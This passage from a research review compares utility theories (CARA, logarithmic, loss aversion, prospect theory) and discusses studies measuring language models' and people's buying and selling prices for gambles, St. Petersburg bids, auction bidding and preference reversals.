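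The agent with the income function would pay $42.50 for the even chance of $100, whatever its wealth. A price that stays the same as stated wealth varies is therefore consistent with CARA, but also with any utility of income and with a model that ignores the balance. Two tests would separate this agent from the CARA agent. Only the agent with the income function would accept an even chance of losing $120 or gaining $1 million. And if offered a choice between the $100 gamble and a sure amount, either one as a gift, it would switch to the sure amount at about $46, almost $4 above its buying price. For a CARA agent, the two prices are the same.

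Cox and Sadiraj also try to use the argument against Rabin's alternative. If someone prefers any sure income x above $100 to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, then even a utility of income implies absurd choices, such as taking $6,000 for sure over an even chance of $4,000 or any larger sum. With suitably adjusted gambles, the result extends to Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory. Loss aversion does not prevent this because every outcome is a gain. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether anyone has preferences like these.

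Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, rejects both points. He argues that the second paradox rests on implausible assumptions about behaviour, and that a utility of income is part of prospect theory and departs from expected utility. In his account, final wealth is I + r + x, where I is initial wealth, r is a reference point that can shift between choices, and x is the outcome relative to that point. Whether to call this expected utility is partly a matter of terminology, but the distinction between I and r matters for prompts, because "You have $1,000" can change I while r stays at zero. In that case, a utility of income predicts no change in the price.

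### A game with an infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game is a harder test of how wealth changes a price. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n dollars, so the prize is $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. A risk-neutral agent should pay everything it has to play, but people offer only small sums.

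Daniel Bernoulli's solution, published in 1738, was that money has logarithmic utility. A buyer's highest price B then satisfies

ln(w) = ½ ln(w + 2 − B) + ¼ ln(w + 4 − B) + ⅛ ln(w + 8 − B) + …

In this version of the game, a buyer with logarithmic utility should pay at most $7.79 with wealth of $100, $10.95 with $1,000, $14.24 with $10,000 and $20.87 with $1 million. Each doubling of wealth adds about a dollar to the price. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay $7.00 at any wealth. Logarithmic utility gives a finite price only because the game's prizes grow slowly enough. If the prize for toss n were exp(2^n) dollars, the expected logarithmic utility would be infinite, but the CARA agent's price would still be finite because its utility is bounded above.

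### How 28 models bid

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, gave the game to 28 language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each time, they asked for the most the model would pay, a buying price, and did not state its wealth. They ran each prompt 10 times at a temperature of 0 and 30 times at 0.7 (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), and used each model's median answer. They switched off extended reasoning for most models.

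At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models made finite bids, with a median of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. The other models bid an infinite amount. Both medians are among the example answers in the prompt, "(e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.)", so the finite bids may reflect those examples rather than the human caution they resemble.

Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways and sorted each model's answers into three groups. "Computationally rational" answers are at a mathematical limit of the task, such as its expected value or the most the model can afford. "Human-like" answers move in the direction the researchers expected of people but stay short of the limit. "Conditionally rational" answers are any other finite answers. The researchers took the labels for human-like behaviour from earlier research because they did not give the same prompts to people.

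The first variant truncates the game at 20 tosses and pays 2^20 dollars if none of them lands heads, so the expected value is exactly $21. At temperature 0, 25 models gave answers in the computationally rational group, and at 0.7, 26 did. At least half of the finite bids for the original game at 0.7 were $10 or less, so at least 11 models must have bid more for the truncated game, even though the original pays at least as much for every sequence of tosses. This is inconsistent with any utility function that rises with money and with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting of probabilities. The models most likely calculated the expected value when it was finite and otherwise gave a conventional small number.

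The label for human-like behaviour is also questionable here, because it requires a lower bid after truncation. Bernoulli's agent would lower its bid by about a cent with $10,000 and by much less with $100. If it answered in whole dollars, it would bid the same for both games and fall into the conditionally rational group.

In the repeated-play variant, the model has $10,000 and can play 100 times at the same price, so it can afford at most $100 per play. Fifteen models reached the computationally rational limit at temperature 0, and 13 did at 0.7. An answer counted as human-like if it was below $100 but above the model's bid for a single play with $100 in total. That comparison changes both the number of plays and the model's wealth, so a higher bid could be due to either. Expected utility theory does not always predict that repetition raises the bid. A CARA agent, for example, would pay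 $7.00 per play for either one play or 100 independent plays. Rabin discusses Paul Samuelson's related result that someone who refuses a bet over a wide enough range of wealth should also refuse 100 of them together. Rabin thinks almost anyone would accept 100 bets that each have an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, since the risk of losing any money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

The numeric endowment prompt is the most direct test of a wealth effect because it states that the model has $100 or $10,000 in total. At both temperatures, 5 models gave human-like answers, bidding more at the higher wealth but still a limited amount. Ten were conditionally rational, with little or no response to wealth, as a perfectly consistent CARA agent would be. The other 13 were computationally rational, mostly because they bid all or nearly all of the endowment. At most 3 models had made infinite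 bids in the original game, so at least 10 of these 13 had made a finite bid before the prompt mentioned any money of their own. They seem to have given the endowment as their answer instead of treating it as their wealth.

**Occupation.** The last variant assigns the model a job in Washington state: grader and sorter of agricultural products, registered nurse, or computer and information systems manager. The prompt does not state the mean wages, which are about $37,000, $119,000 and $235,000. Only 4 models at temperature 0 and 6 at 0.7 raised their bids with each step up in income. The rest gave the same bid for different jobs or changed it in some other pattern. But the expected effect is small. If we treat a year's wages as wealth, Bernoulli's agent would bid about $16, $18 and $19, and a model that tends to give round numbers could easily answer $20 each time.

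At temperature 0, asking the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like results from 13 to 27 out of 112 combinations of model and variant. So the low bids in the original game are poor evidence of a stable aversion to risk. The truncation results are the clearest evidence for this conclusion because they don't depend on any assumption about how people or models should respond to wealth.

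### What else a balance tells the model

A stated balance can limit the agent's bid as well as set its wealth. If a prompt gives a risk-neutral agent $30 and no way to borrow, it can offer at most $30 for the even chance of $100, so it looks risk-averse. Zhu and colleagues' prompt avoids this problem because the model is "starting with $100 in capital" and the gambles pay at most $100. But the balance equals the top prize, so a bid of $100 could come from copying either number. A $100 balance is also about the worst for telling the logarithmic agent from the CARA agent by their buying prices.

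A balance can also put the agent at risk of losing everything, as both options do in the $70,000 item from Dhoot and colleagues. A logarithmic agent with $70,001, which would still have a dollar after losing, clearly prefers the 78% chance of $890,000 to the 86% chance of $28,000. A model that picks the safer option might be strongly risk-averse about money in general, or it might be avoiding an empty account. Raising the balance to $700,000 without changing the payoffs would help to show which, because the CARA agent would not change its choice.

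Asking a model to play a rich or poor character can introduce still more differences besides wealth. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds in one of three roles, each with a balance and a goal. A winning bet paid double. The chance of winning was 50%, 35%, or a rate that started at 40% and rose after losses, but the model did not know the odds.

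| Role | Balance | Goal in the prompt | Mean rounds | Mean bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | $6.74 |

If risk aversion falls with wealth, the poor player should be the most reluctant to gamble, but it played by far the longest. Dubedy attributes this to prospect theory, in which people take more risks when they feel they are facing a loss. But the poor player had not lost anything when it started, and its instructions were to take risks, while the rich player's were to avoid them. Dubedy points out that the prompts did not specify sessions 34 times as long, but an instruction can have a large effect without specifying its size. He accepts that the model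 may be acting out a stereotype of rich and poor people, and his data cannot rule this out. He also lists the 200-fold difference in balances as a confound. Giving the player with $50 the rich player's goal, and the rich player the poor player's goal, would separate the effect of money from the effect of the instruction.

Whether greater wealth appears to increase or decrease risk-taking depends on the measure. The middle player's average bet was more than three times the poor player's, which suggests that wealthier players are more willing to take risks. But the poor player bet 13.5% of its starting balance per round, while the middle player bet 4.5%. An agent with CRRA preferences would bet the same share at any wealth when the odds are the same, so comparing the players with such an agent requires both measures.

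Leaving the balance out of a prompt avoids these problems but leaves the model's wealth unspecified. The model might answer as if it had nothing, as if it had an ordinary person's savings, or as if the question were about someone else. The assumed wealth greatly affects what a bid in the St. Petersburg game implies. An agent with logarithmic utility would bid $10 if it had about $500 and $20 if it had about $545,000, so the two median bids for the original game fit agents whose wealth differs by a factor of about 1,000.

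Stating a balance narrows this range but doesn't always eliminate it, because cash is only part of wealth. *Risk-Averse AIs* defines wealth to include future payments, so a nurse with $100 in the bank and a secure salary is far richer than an agent with $100 and no prospect of earning more. With logarithmic utility, the nurse should be willing to pay nearly $50 for the even chance of $100, and the other agent $38.20.

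## The gap between buying and selling prices in people and in language models

The gap between people's buying and selling prices is often much larger than their wealth can explain. Owners tend to ask more for a thing than other people would pay for it, which economists call the endowment effect. In the best-known demonstration, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and let them trade with the others. If owning a mug didn't change its value, about half of the mugs should have changed hands, but fewer did. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Sellers ask for more because they count the mug as a loss, and buyers offer less because they count the money as a loss.

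### Loss aversion and the $100 gamble

Suppose a mug is worth $6 to an agent that gives losses twice the weight of gains. As an owner, it counts giving up the mug as a $12 loss, so it asks $12. As a buyer, it pays at most $3, because a $3 loss counts as much as a $6 gain. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, set out the equations behind this example and extend them to gambles, where it is less obvious what an owner loses by selling.

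One answer comes from third-generation prospect theory, which Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden published in 2008. The agent compares what it gets with what it would otherwise have had, separately for heads and for tails. Suppose it values every dollar equally, apart from doubling its losses. A buyer of the even chance of $100 gains 100 − B if the coin lands heads and loses B if it lands tails, so its highest price satisfies

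½ × (100 − B) = ½ × 2 × B,

which gives a buying price of $33.33. An owner who sells gives up $100 if the coin lands heads, for a net loss of 100 − S, and gains S if it lands tails. Its lowest price satisfies

½ × S = ½ × 2 × (100 − S),

which gives a selling price of $66.67. Wealth appears in neither equation, so the gap is the same for a rich agent and a poor one. Using Tversky and Kahneman's slightly curved value function, x^0.88, changes the prices only to $31 and $69.

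This agent is risk-neutral when it has nothing to lose. If it could choose either the ticket or a sure amount of money as a gift, it would switch to the money at $50. This switching point is halfway between its buying and selling prices, whereas under expected utility theory it would equal the selling price.

The agent's two prices also add up to $100, as the buying and issuing prices of any expected utility maximiser do. An owner who compares outcomes in this way counts a sold ticket that wins as a $100 loss, just as someone who issued the ticket would. Checking whether the prices add up to $100 therefore doesn't distinguish a loss-averse owner from a model that has mistaken selling for issuing, but asking how much money the agent would have after the sale still does.

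In a rival theory by Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), the owner of a ticket already expects an uncertain payoff, and compares each outcome with every outcome it expected. If the owner values every dollar equally, it asks $50 however much weight it gives to losses, and loss aversion lowers only the buying price. Suppose each dollar counts once as money, plus once more if it is a gain or twice more if it is a loss. A dollar gained then counts as 2 and a dollar lost counts as 3, so the buyer offers the price B at which 2 × (100 − B) = 3B, which is $40.

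### Both prices from 4,000 American adults

In both theories, the gap grows with loss aversion. Chapman and colleagues tested this in four online surveys between 2015 and 2020. The surveys covered 4,000 American adults, 1,465 of whom answered a second time about six months later. Some of the participants' choices determined how many points they earned, with a thousand points worth about $1.

The researchers measured the selling price by giving participants a ticket with an even chance of 10,000 points or nothing, and a list of choices between keeping it and selling it for various sums. They measured the buying price by giving participants 10,000 points and a list of prices at which they could buy the same ticket. Each person gave buying and selling prices for two tickets, answering one set of questions near the start of the survey and the other near the end.

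On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68% when buying. For the even chance of $100, that would be $45 and $34. Wealth can't explain the difference, because a buyer who pays less than 10,000 points keeps the rest and so is slightly richer than an owner who has only the ticket. If risk aversion falls with wealth, people should have offered slightly more than they asked.

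About 58% of people asked more than they offered, 12% gave the same price for both and 30% asked less, which is a reversed gap. A price list only gives a range for each price, so some of the small reversed gaps may not be real, and Chapman and colleagues found a share as low as 15% when they coded the answers in other ways. But someone with a reversed gap on one ticket had a 65% chance of a reversed gap on the other, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of them. A language model that asks less than it offers is therefore behaving as a minority of people do.

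The selling price was on average 2.07 times the buying price, close to the ratio of 2.1 that Lewandowski cites for lotteries, but the median ratio was only 1.18. A few people with very low buying prices can raise the average ratio a lot, so the median better describes the typical person.

Economists have long disagreed about whether such gaps reflect preferences. Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued that they come from misunderstanding the pricing procedure, and found no gap for mugs under procedures designed to prevent this. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) replied that the gap persists for lotteries under the same procedures. Chapman and colleagues report that, across the five lotteries in the 2011 study, the average ratio of selling to buying price ranged from 1.11 to 2.19 and the median from 1 to 1.33. They trained their own participants to use price lists and checked that they understood them.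 Excluding people who failed an attention check in the 2020 survey did not change the results.

### Loss aversion does not predict the gap

If loss aversion causes the gap, the most loss-averse people should have the largest gaps. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways:

- the largest loss a person would risk for a fixed gain at even odds (an agent that doubles its losses would risk 2,500 points to gain 5,000);
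- the sure amount that is exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing the same sum (the same agent would pay 1,250 points to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 5,000);
- an estimate of the weight on losses from ten choices, with each question selected in light of the person's earlier answers.

The gap was almost unrelated to the acceptable loss or the estimated weight. People who looked loss-averse on the sure-amount measure had smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theories predict. Chapman and colleagues attribute this to the form of the question. The sure amount is a certainty equivalent, and people who give low certainty equivalents also tend to give low selling prices.

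Other studies have found the predicted relationship. Dean and Ortoleva (2019) found it in students at Brown University, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2022) found it in a non-student sample in Germany when the item for sale was a physical object. Chapman and colleagues found hints of it among the people who scored highest on a short intelligence test. Chapman and colleagues' evidence against loss aversion is strongest for gambles and for the general population. Loss aversion could more plausibly explain the gap for mugs.

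### One person with two attitudes to risk

The two prices were also almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1. Expected utility theory implies that a person's buying and selling prices for a $10 ticket should be practically identical, so the people who ask the most should also offer the most. Random error is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. When Chapman and colleagues measured the same thing twice, for example by asking for selling prices for two tickets, the answers had a correlation of between 0.64 and 0.83, and correcting for the remaining error barely changed the result. Third-generation prospect theory doesn't fit either. If people value dollars equally and differ only in loss aversion, it implies that each person's two prices add up to the prize, which would make the correlation −1.

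Students' buying and selling prices are a little more closely correlated. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on 3,000 of the adults, also analysed published experiments on university students and found a correlation of around 0.15 to 0.2. Even at 0.2, one price accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other.

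Buying and selling prices are related to different measures of risk aversion. In the 2016 survey, selling prices had a correlation of 0.66 with certainty equivalents from ordinary price lists, in which the gamble stays fixed and the sure amount varies. Buying prices had almost no correlation with those certainty equivalents, but were related to responses on another kind of list, in which the sure amount stays fixed and the gamble's prize varies. Chapman and colleagues explain this with an idea from earlier research, that people may treat whichever option stays fixed throughout a list as something they already own. They would then treat choices on the first kind of list as selling a gamble and choices on the second kind as spending money on one.

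A person can therefore be cautious as a buyer and bold as a seller. If that is common, calling someone risk-averse from one kind of price does little to predict the other price they would give. The difference would matter for the payments proposed in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Under the CARA formula, a price of $45 for the $100 gamble corresponds to an α of about 0.004, and a price of $34 to an α of about 0.014. With the probabilities in that paper's main example, the necessary offer would be about $980 in the first case and $285 in the second. Buying and selling prices are almost unrelated, so no general rule can convert one into the other for an individual.

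Chapman and colleagues think cautious utility is one theory that fits their data. In this theory, people are unsure how many dollars a ticket is worth. Someone who thinks it is worth between $34 and $45 won't sell for less than $45 or buy for more than $34. Loss aversion comes from a separate uncertainty about how to weigh gains against losses, so it need not predict the gap. If the theory is right, the gap should shrink when an agent is certain of a gamble's value, as a model might be if it calculates the expected value and treats that as the answer.

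### Models that answer with the expected value

Many models have answered in this way. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) put 14 questions from an international survey to seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model every question 100 times at a temperature of 0.7 and took its median answer. They asked for the most the model would pay to play each of six gambles and to avoid each of two possible losses. They did not specify the model's wealth, asked for its own preference, and told it that no calculation was needed.

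The table below compares the models' answers with those of people in 53 countries. Erdem and Ashok publish averages for countries and models combined, so the last column shows what remains after subtracting the models.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median across models | Average of the countries' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $10 | $3 |
| 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $60 | $15 |
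| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $90 | $30 |
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $10 | $91 | $91 | $29 |
| 60% chance of $400 | $240 | $240 | $30 |
| 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $178 |
| Avoiding a 60% chance of losing $80 | $48 | $48 | $25 |
| Avoiding a 60% chance of losing $100 | $60 | $60 | $32 |

On four of the eight questions, every model's median was exactly the expected value. On the other four, some medians differed from it. One model offered only $10 for the gamble that pays at least $10, and one offered $160 for the 60% chance of $400.

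The models would pay $60 to gain a 60% chance of winning $100 and $60 to avoid a 60% chance of losing $100. These prices rule out several kinds of agent. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would pay $47.69 for the gain and $70.85 to avoid the loss. An agent that values every dollar equally but weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would pay $42.86 and $60. A risk-neutral agent would pay $60 for each, but a model that answers every question of this type by multiplying the probability by the amount would give the same answers, whatever it would do in a real choice.

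The models also answered a question about how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing $25. The median answer was $25, which indicates no loss aversion, although one model answered $50. The last question, about a possible loss of $100, does not help measure loss aversion, because both outcomes of the gamble are losses as printed in the paper, and the models' answers ranged from $100 to $250.

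Erdem and Ashok did not ask for selling prices, so they could not measure a price gap. A model that multiplies to get its buying price would probably multiply to get its selling price too, and the two prices would then be equal. Equal prices would be weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter to the model, because the calculation doesn't take ownership into account.

### Lower selling prices for household goods

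Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked several open models for buying and selling prices of small items such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella, which have no expected value to calculate. In the selling version, the prompt told the model that it had just been given the item and asked for "the MINIMUM price you would ACCEPT to sell it". In the buying version, the model did not own the item, and the prompt asked for "the MAXIMUM price you would PAY to buy it".

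Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an average selling price of $5.17 and an average buying price of $7.89, a reversed gap of $2.72. The other models that Tak and colleagues tested, versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, also had lower selling prices than buying prices. All of these models are far weaker than the best ones now available, so the result may not hold for stronger models. One of the items was a raffle ticket, which is a kind of gamble, but the published averages combine it with the other items.

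Tak and colleagues then tried to induce emotions in Qwen3-4B, either by prompting it to act as if it felt an emotion or by adding a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activations as it ran.

| Condition | Selling price | Buying price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 | −$2.72 |
| Sadness, by prompt | $4.45 | $7.44 | −$2.99 |
| Sadness, by activations | $5.21 | $9.95 | −$4.74 |
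| Disgust, by prompt | $3.18 | $4.82 | −$1.64 |
| Disgust, by activations | $4.12 | $10.14 | −$6.02 |

In human experiments, sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices, while disgust lowers both. Only disgust induced by a prompt moved both of the model's prices in the same direction as in people. The gap stayed negative throughout, but its size varied more than threefold, so its direction is much better established than its size.

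Qwen3-4B's risk preferences in gambles do not explain these prices. When it chose between a gamble and a sure amount, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. It also showed little loss aversion in 50-50 gambles with gains and losses of $5 to $14. If we apply the equations for the mug to its prices for goods, they imply that it weights losses about 0.8 times as much as gains, but its choices about gambles show no such underweighting of losses. A reversed gap for goods is therefore a poor basis for predicting the same model's selling price for a gamble.

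### Explanations for the reversed gap

Telling a model that it owns a mug does not give it one. In a separate task, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned at length about whether to answer "Indifferent" because it could not receive money, though it finally chose the $30. If a model ignores ownership, its buying and selling prices should be equal. That would explain why there is no endowment effect, but not why the selling price is lower than the buying price.

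People often sell things because they no longer want them, which could explain why Qwen3-4B's selling price of $5.17 was below its buying price of $7.89. Tak and colleagues tested this explanation with two more versions of the selling question. In one, the model had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that someone else wanted to buy. Qwen3-4B asked $3.84 in the first version and $4.13 in the second. Tak and colleagues conclude that a wish to get rid of the item can lower the price but does not fully explain the gap, since $4.13 is still far below the buying price. The gift version's price was also about a dollar below the original selling price. This strengthens the case against the explanation, because if the model had read the original question as being about an unwanted item, describing a gift with a willing buyer should have raised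 its price.

Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to set prices that are fair to the other person. The $4.13 fits this idea well. The model gets the item for free in both the original and gift versions, but only the gift version mentions a person who wants it. A self-interested seller should ask at least as much after learning that there is a buyer, but a considerate one might ask less. However, the wordings differ in other small ways, and the comparison comes from one small model. A stronger test would remove the person the model could be fair to, by replacing the buyer with a machine that draws a price at random, as in the BDM mechanism.

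**Resale prices.** People usually buy new goods in shops and sell their own goods second-hand for less. A model that answers with typical prices from its training data might give a shop price when it buys and a resale price when it sells. The prompts describe the item as brand new in both cases, which should reduce the difference but might not remove it. Resale prices give no reason to expect a gap for a ticket with an even chance of $100, since the ticket doesn't wear out and no shop sells it at a standard price.

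The words "minimum" and "maximum" might reverse the gap even if a model has no concern for fairness. In a successful sale, the seller's minimum is below the agreed price and the buyer's maximum is above it, so a model might start from a typical price for a mug, then subtract something when asked for a minimum and add something when asked for a maximum. Erdem and Ashok's results suggest that this doesn't happen with simple gambles, because their question also asked for a maximum and the models did not go above the expected value. Asking for the price at which the model would be equally happy with the item or the money would avoid both words.

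### Bargaining habits in auctions

Bargaining can also widen the gap in the usual direction. A buyer looking for a good deal offers less than the item is worth to it, and a seller asks more. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that models underbid like this even when they had nothing to gain from it. They ran three-bidder auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B as bidders. The prompt told each bidder what the item was worth to it, between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so the best bid was the item's full value, for the same reason that an honest price is best in the BDM mechanism.

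On average, the models bid $2.67 less than the item was worth to them. The short plans they wrote before bidding were most often to bid just below their value to leave a profit. That makes sense if winners pay their own bids, but not under these rules. GPT-4o wrote that it would bid below its value in 68% of its plans for this auction and in 66% of its plans for one where winners paid their own bids. It seems to have followed a general bidding habit instead of working out the best bid under these rules.

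A similar habit could create a false price gap under the BDM mechanism. A model that values the even chance of $100 at $50 might offer $45 as a buyer and ask $55 as a seller because it is trying to make a profit. An explanation in the prompt may help. When Zhu, Shah and Parkes told bidders that the bid determined whether they won, not what they paid, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. The improvement was statistically significant on its own but narrowly missed the 5% level after they corrected for the twenty prompts they compared. They also report that more capable models already bid close to the best amount, so newer models may need less help.

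One of the twenty prompts compared the bidder's willingness to accept a selling price with its willingness to pay a buying price. The average error of bids relative to the item's value fell from $3.13 to $2.46, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another task, models acted as students applying to four schools. A student does best by ranking the schools in its true order of preference, which the prompt states. The same framing raised the proportion of pairs of schools in the wrong order from 4.2% to about 12.6%. This is a reason not to explain the price gap to a model before asking for its prices, although the result isn't an endowment effect, since the students don't buy or sell anything.

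Other prompts set the bidder's attitude to risk by stating its buying price for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing, which was $4 for a risk-averse bidder, $5 for a risk-neutral one and $6 for a risk-seeking one. Attitude to risk should make no difference in this auction, because bidding the full value is best for anyone who prefers more money to less. But risk-averse bidders bid $4.71 below their value on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above its value when it was risk-seeking. The models appear to have treated the price for one gamble as an instruction to be cautious or bold in general. An example price in a prompt could therefore affect a model's answers to unrelated questions.

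### What each explanation predicts for the even gamble

Tak and colleagues asked models for both buying and selling prices, but mainly for goods. Erdem and Ashok used gambles but asked only for buying prices. Neither study varied the model's stated wealth. Asking for both prices of the even chance of $100 at two levels of wealth would distinguish between many of the explanations. The table gives the buying price first and the selling price second, to the nearest dollar.

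| How the agent answers | With $100 | With $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises logarithmic utility | $38, $41 | $49, $49 |
| Maximises CARA utility, α = 0.01 | $38, $38 | $38, $38 |
| Maximises CARA utility, but mistakes selling for issuing | $38, $62 | $38, $62 |
| Doubles losses, comparing heads with heads and tails with tails | $33, $67 | $33, $67 |
| Doubles losses, comparing each outcome with all expected outcomes | $40, $50 | $40, $50 |
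| Calculates the expected value | $50, $50 | $50, $50 |
| Bargains for a profit around the expected value | Below $50, above $50 | Below $50, above $50 |
| Adjusts the expected value for "minimum" and "maximum" | Above $50, below $50 | Above $50, below $50 |

A large gap that stays the same at both levels can't come from logarithmic utility. The size of the gap is less informative, because an agent that bargains for a profit could produce almost any pair of prices on either side of $50, including those of the loss-averse agent in the fourth row. Offering each agent a gamble with an even chance of losing $40 or gaining $60 would help to tell them apart. The loss-averse agent refuses the gamble because it counts the possible $40 loss as $80. An agent that values the ticket at $50 and only wants a bargain accepts it, since there is no price to negotiate.

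## When choices and prices disagree

The price an agent puts on a gamble should predict some of its choices. If an agent would sell an even chance of winning $100 for $38, it should prefer a sure $40 to the gamble. But with some pairs of gambles, people regularly choose one and put a higher price on the other, a pattern that psychologists call preference reversal.

### A likely prize and an unlikely one

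*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives a typical pair of bets. The P-bet, named for its high probability, has a 94% chance of paying $4.75. The $-bet, named for its large prize, has a 19% chance of paying $23.50. Both have an expected value of about $4.47. Most people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet.

Suppose an agent chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but asks $4 to sell the P-bet and $6 to sell the $-bet. Its prices imply that the P-bet is as good as a sure $4 and the $-bet is as good as a sure $6. Since $6 is better than $4, the $-bet must be better, yet the agent chose the P-bet.

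This is a contradiction only if three things are true. The agent's preferences have to be transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Each price it states has to be the sum it finds as good as the gamble. And both its choice and its prices have to be free of noise, because a careless choice or price could produce the same pattern.

Offering the agent a sure $5 helps to show which premise fails. If it takes the $5 over the $-bet, its $6 price for that bet was too high. If it prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $5, and $5 to the P-bet, its choices are circular and the prices did not cause the reversal. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a test like this in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) and traced most reversals to overpriced $-bets and only a small share to circular choices.

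The prices also have to be selling prices, because buying prices can produce an apparent reversal even when the agent maximises expected utility. The logarithmic agent with $100 would choose a 90% chance of $100 over a sure $83 if it could have either one as a gift, but it would pay only $80.25 for the gamble and up to $83 for the sure sum. People usually show the opposite pattern, choosing the safer P-bet but putting a higher price on the riskier $-bet.

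### Reversals in experiments on people

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the pattern in 1971 and repeated the experiment in Las Vegas in 1973. David Grether and Charles Plott brought the pattern to economists' attention in 1979. Collins and James (2015) note that these studies usually compare a direct choice with a selling price under the BDM mechanism, and that the reversals persisted when Grether and Plott changed the method.

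People can be inconsistent in either direction, so it matters which direction is more common. The proportion who choose the P-bet minus the proportion who price it higher equals the proportion with the usual reversal minus the proportion with the opposite one. So when the usual reversal is more common, people look more risk-averse when they choose than when they set prices.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) collected 323 earlier experiments, nearly all from research on preference reversals. In 72% of them, more people chose the safer option than priced it higher. The difference was statistically significant in 56%.

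### Attention to the prize

One explanation is that asking for a value in dollars draws attention to the dollar prize. Someone pricing the $-bet might start from $23.50 and not reduce it enough for the low chance of winning. The same error can add less to the P-bet's price because its prize is only $4.75. When the same person chooses between the bets, they may focus more on the P-bet's 94% chance of winning. If this explanation is right, people will overprice $-bets, and reversals will become rarer when people state values in a unit other than money.

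### A payment rule that stops working

The BDM mechanism might produce reversals by itself. In 1987, the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that it may not reveal an agent's true price if the agent violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases. An agent that violates the axiom may treat the whole procedure as one large gamble instead of judging each random price separately, and stating a false price may make that gamble more attractive.

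For example, suppose an agent values every dollar equally but gives a probability p of receiving at least a certain amount a weight of p². It values the even chance of $100 at 0.5² × $100, or $25. If the random price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 and the agent states a selling price of 100s dollars, it has a probability of 1 − s/2 of ending up with at least that much. Applying the weights to every possible amount, the procedure is worth

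100 × [s(1 − s/2)² + ((1 − s/2)³ − (s/2)³)/3]

dollars. This is highest when s² − 3s + 1 = 0, which gives s = 0.382. The agent does best by asking $38.20, which makes the procedure worth $42.42 to it, compared with $41.41 if it honestly asks $25.

The same agent would ask exactly $30 for a sure $30, since no other price could give it a better result for any draw. So it would choose a sure $30 over the gamble but ask more than $30 for the gamble, even though its preferences are transitive. This explanation of reversals depends on the random draw, so it can't explain reversals when an agent states prices without one.

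### Bets that are hard to compare with money

Shubatt and Yang argue that people have stable preferences but find some options hard to compare. In their theory, a comparison is easier when the difference in value is large relative to the difference in payoffs. For an agent that values every dollar equally, the ease of comparing a gamble X with a sure amount c depends on the ratio

|E X − c| / E|X − c|.

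The numerator is the difference between the gamble's expected value and the sure amount. The denominator is the average distance between the gamble's payoff and the sure amount. For a sure $4, the ratio is 0.49 for the P-bet and only 0.07 for the $-bet. The numerator is 47 cents in both cases, but the $-bet has a larger denominator because it pays either far more than $4 or nothing.

People who are unsure where a gamble belongs on a price list tend to switch near the middle. If the list runs from $0 to the gamble's prize, the middle is about $2.38 for the P-bet and $11.75 for the $-bet. Even if both prices moved only a tenth of the way from the expected value to the middle, the P-bet's price would be $4.26 and the $-bet's $5.19. The $-bet is harder to compare with money, so its price should move further. A direct choice has no list with a middle, so difficulty makes choices noisier but doesn't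 favour either bet.

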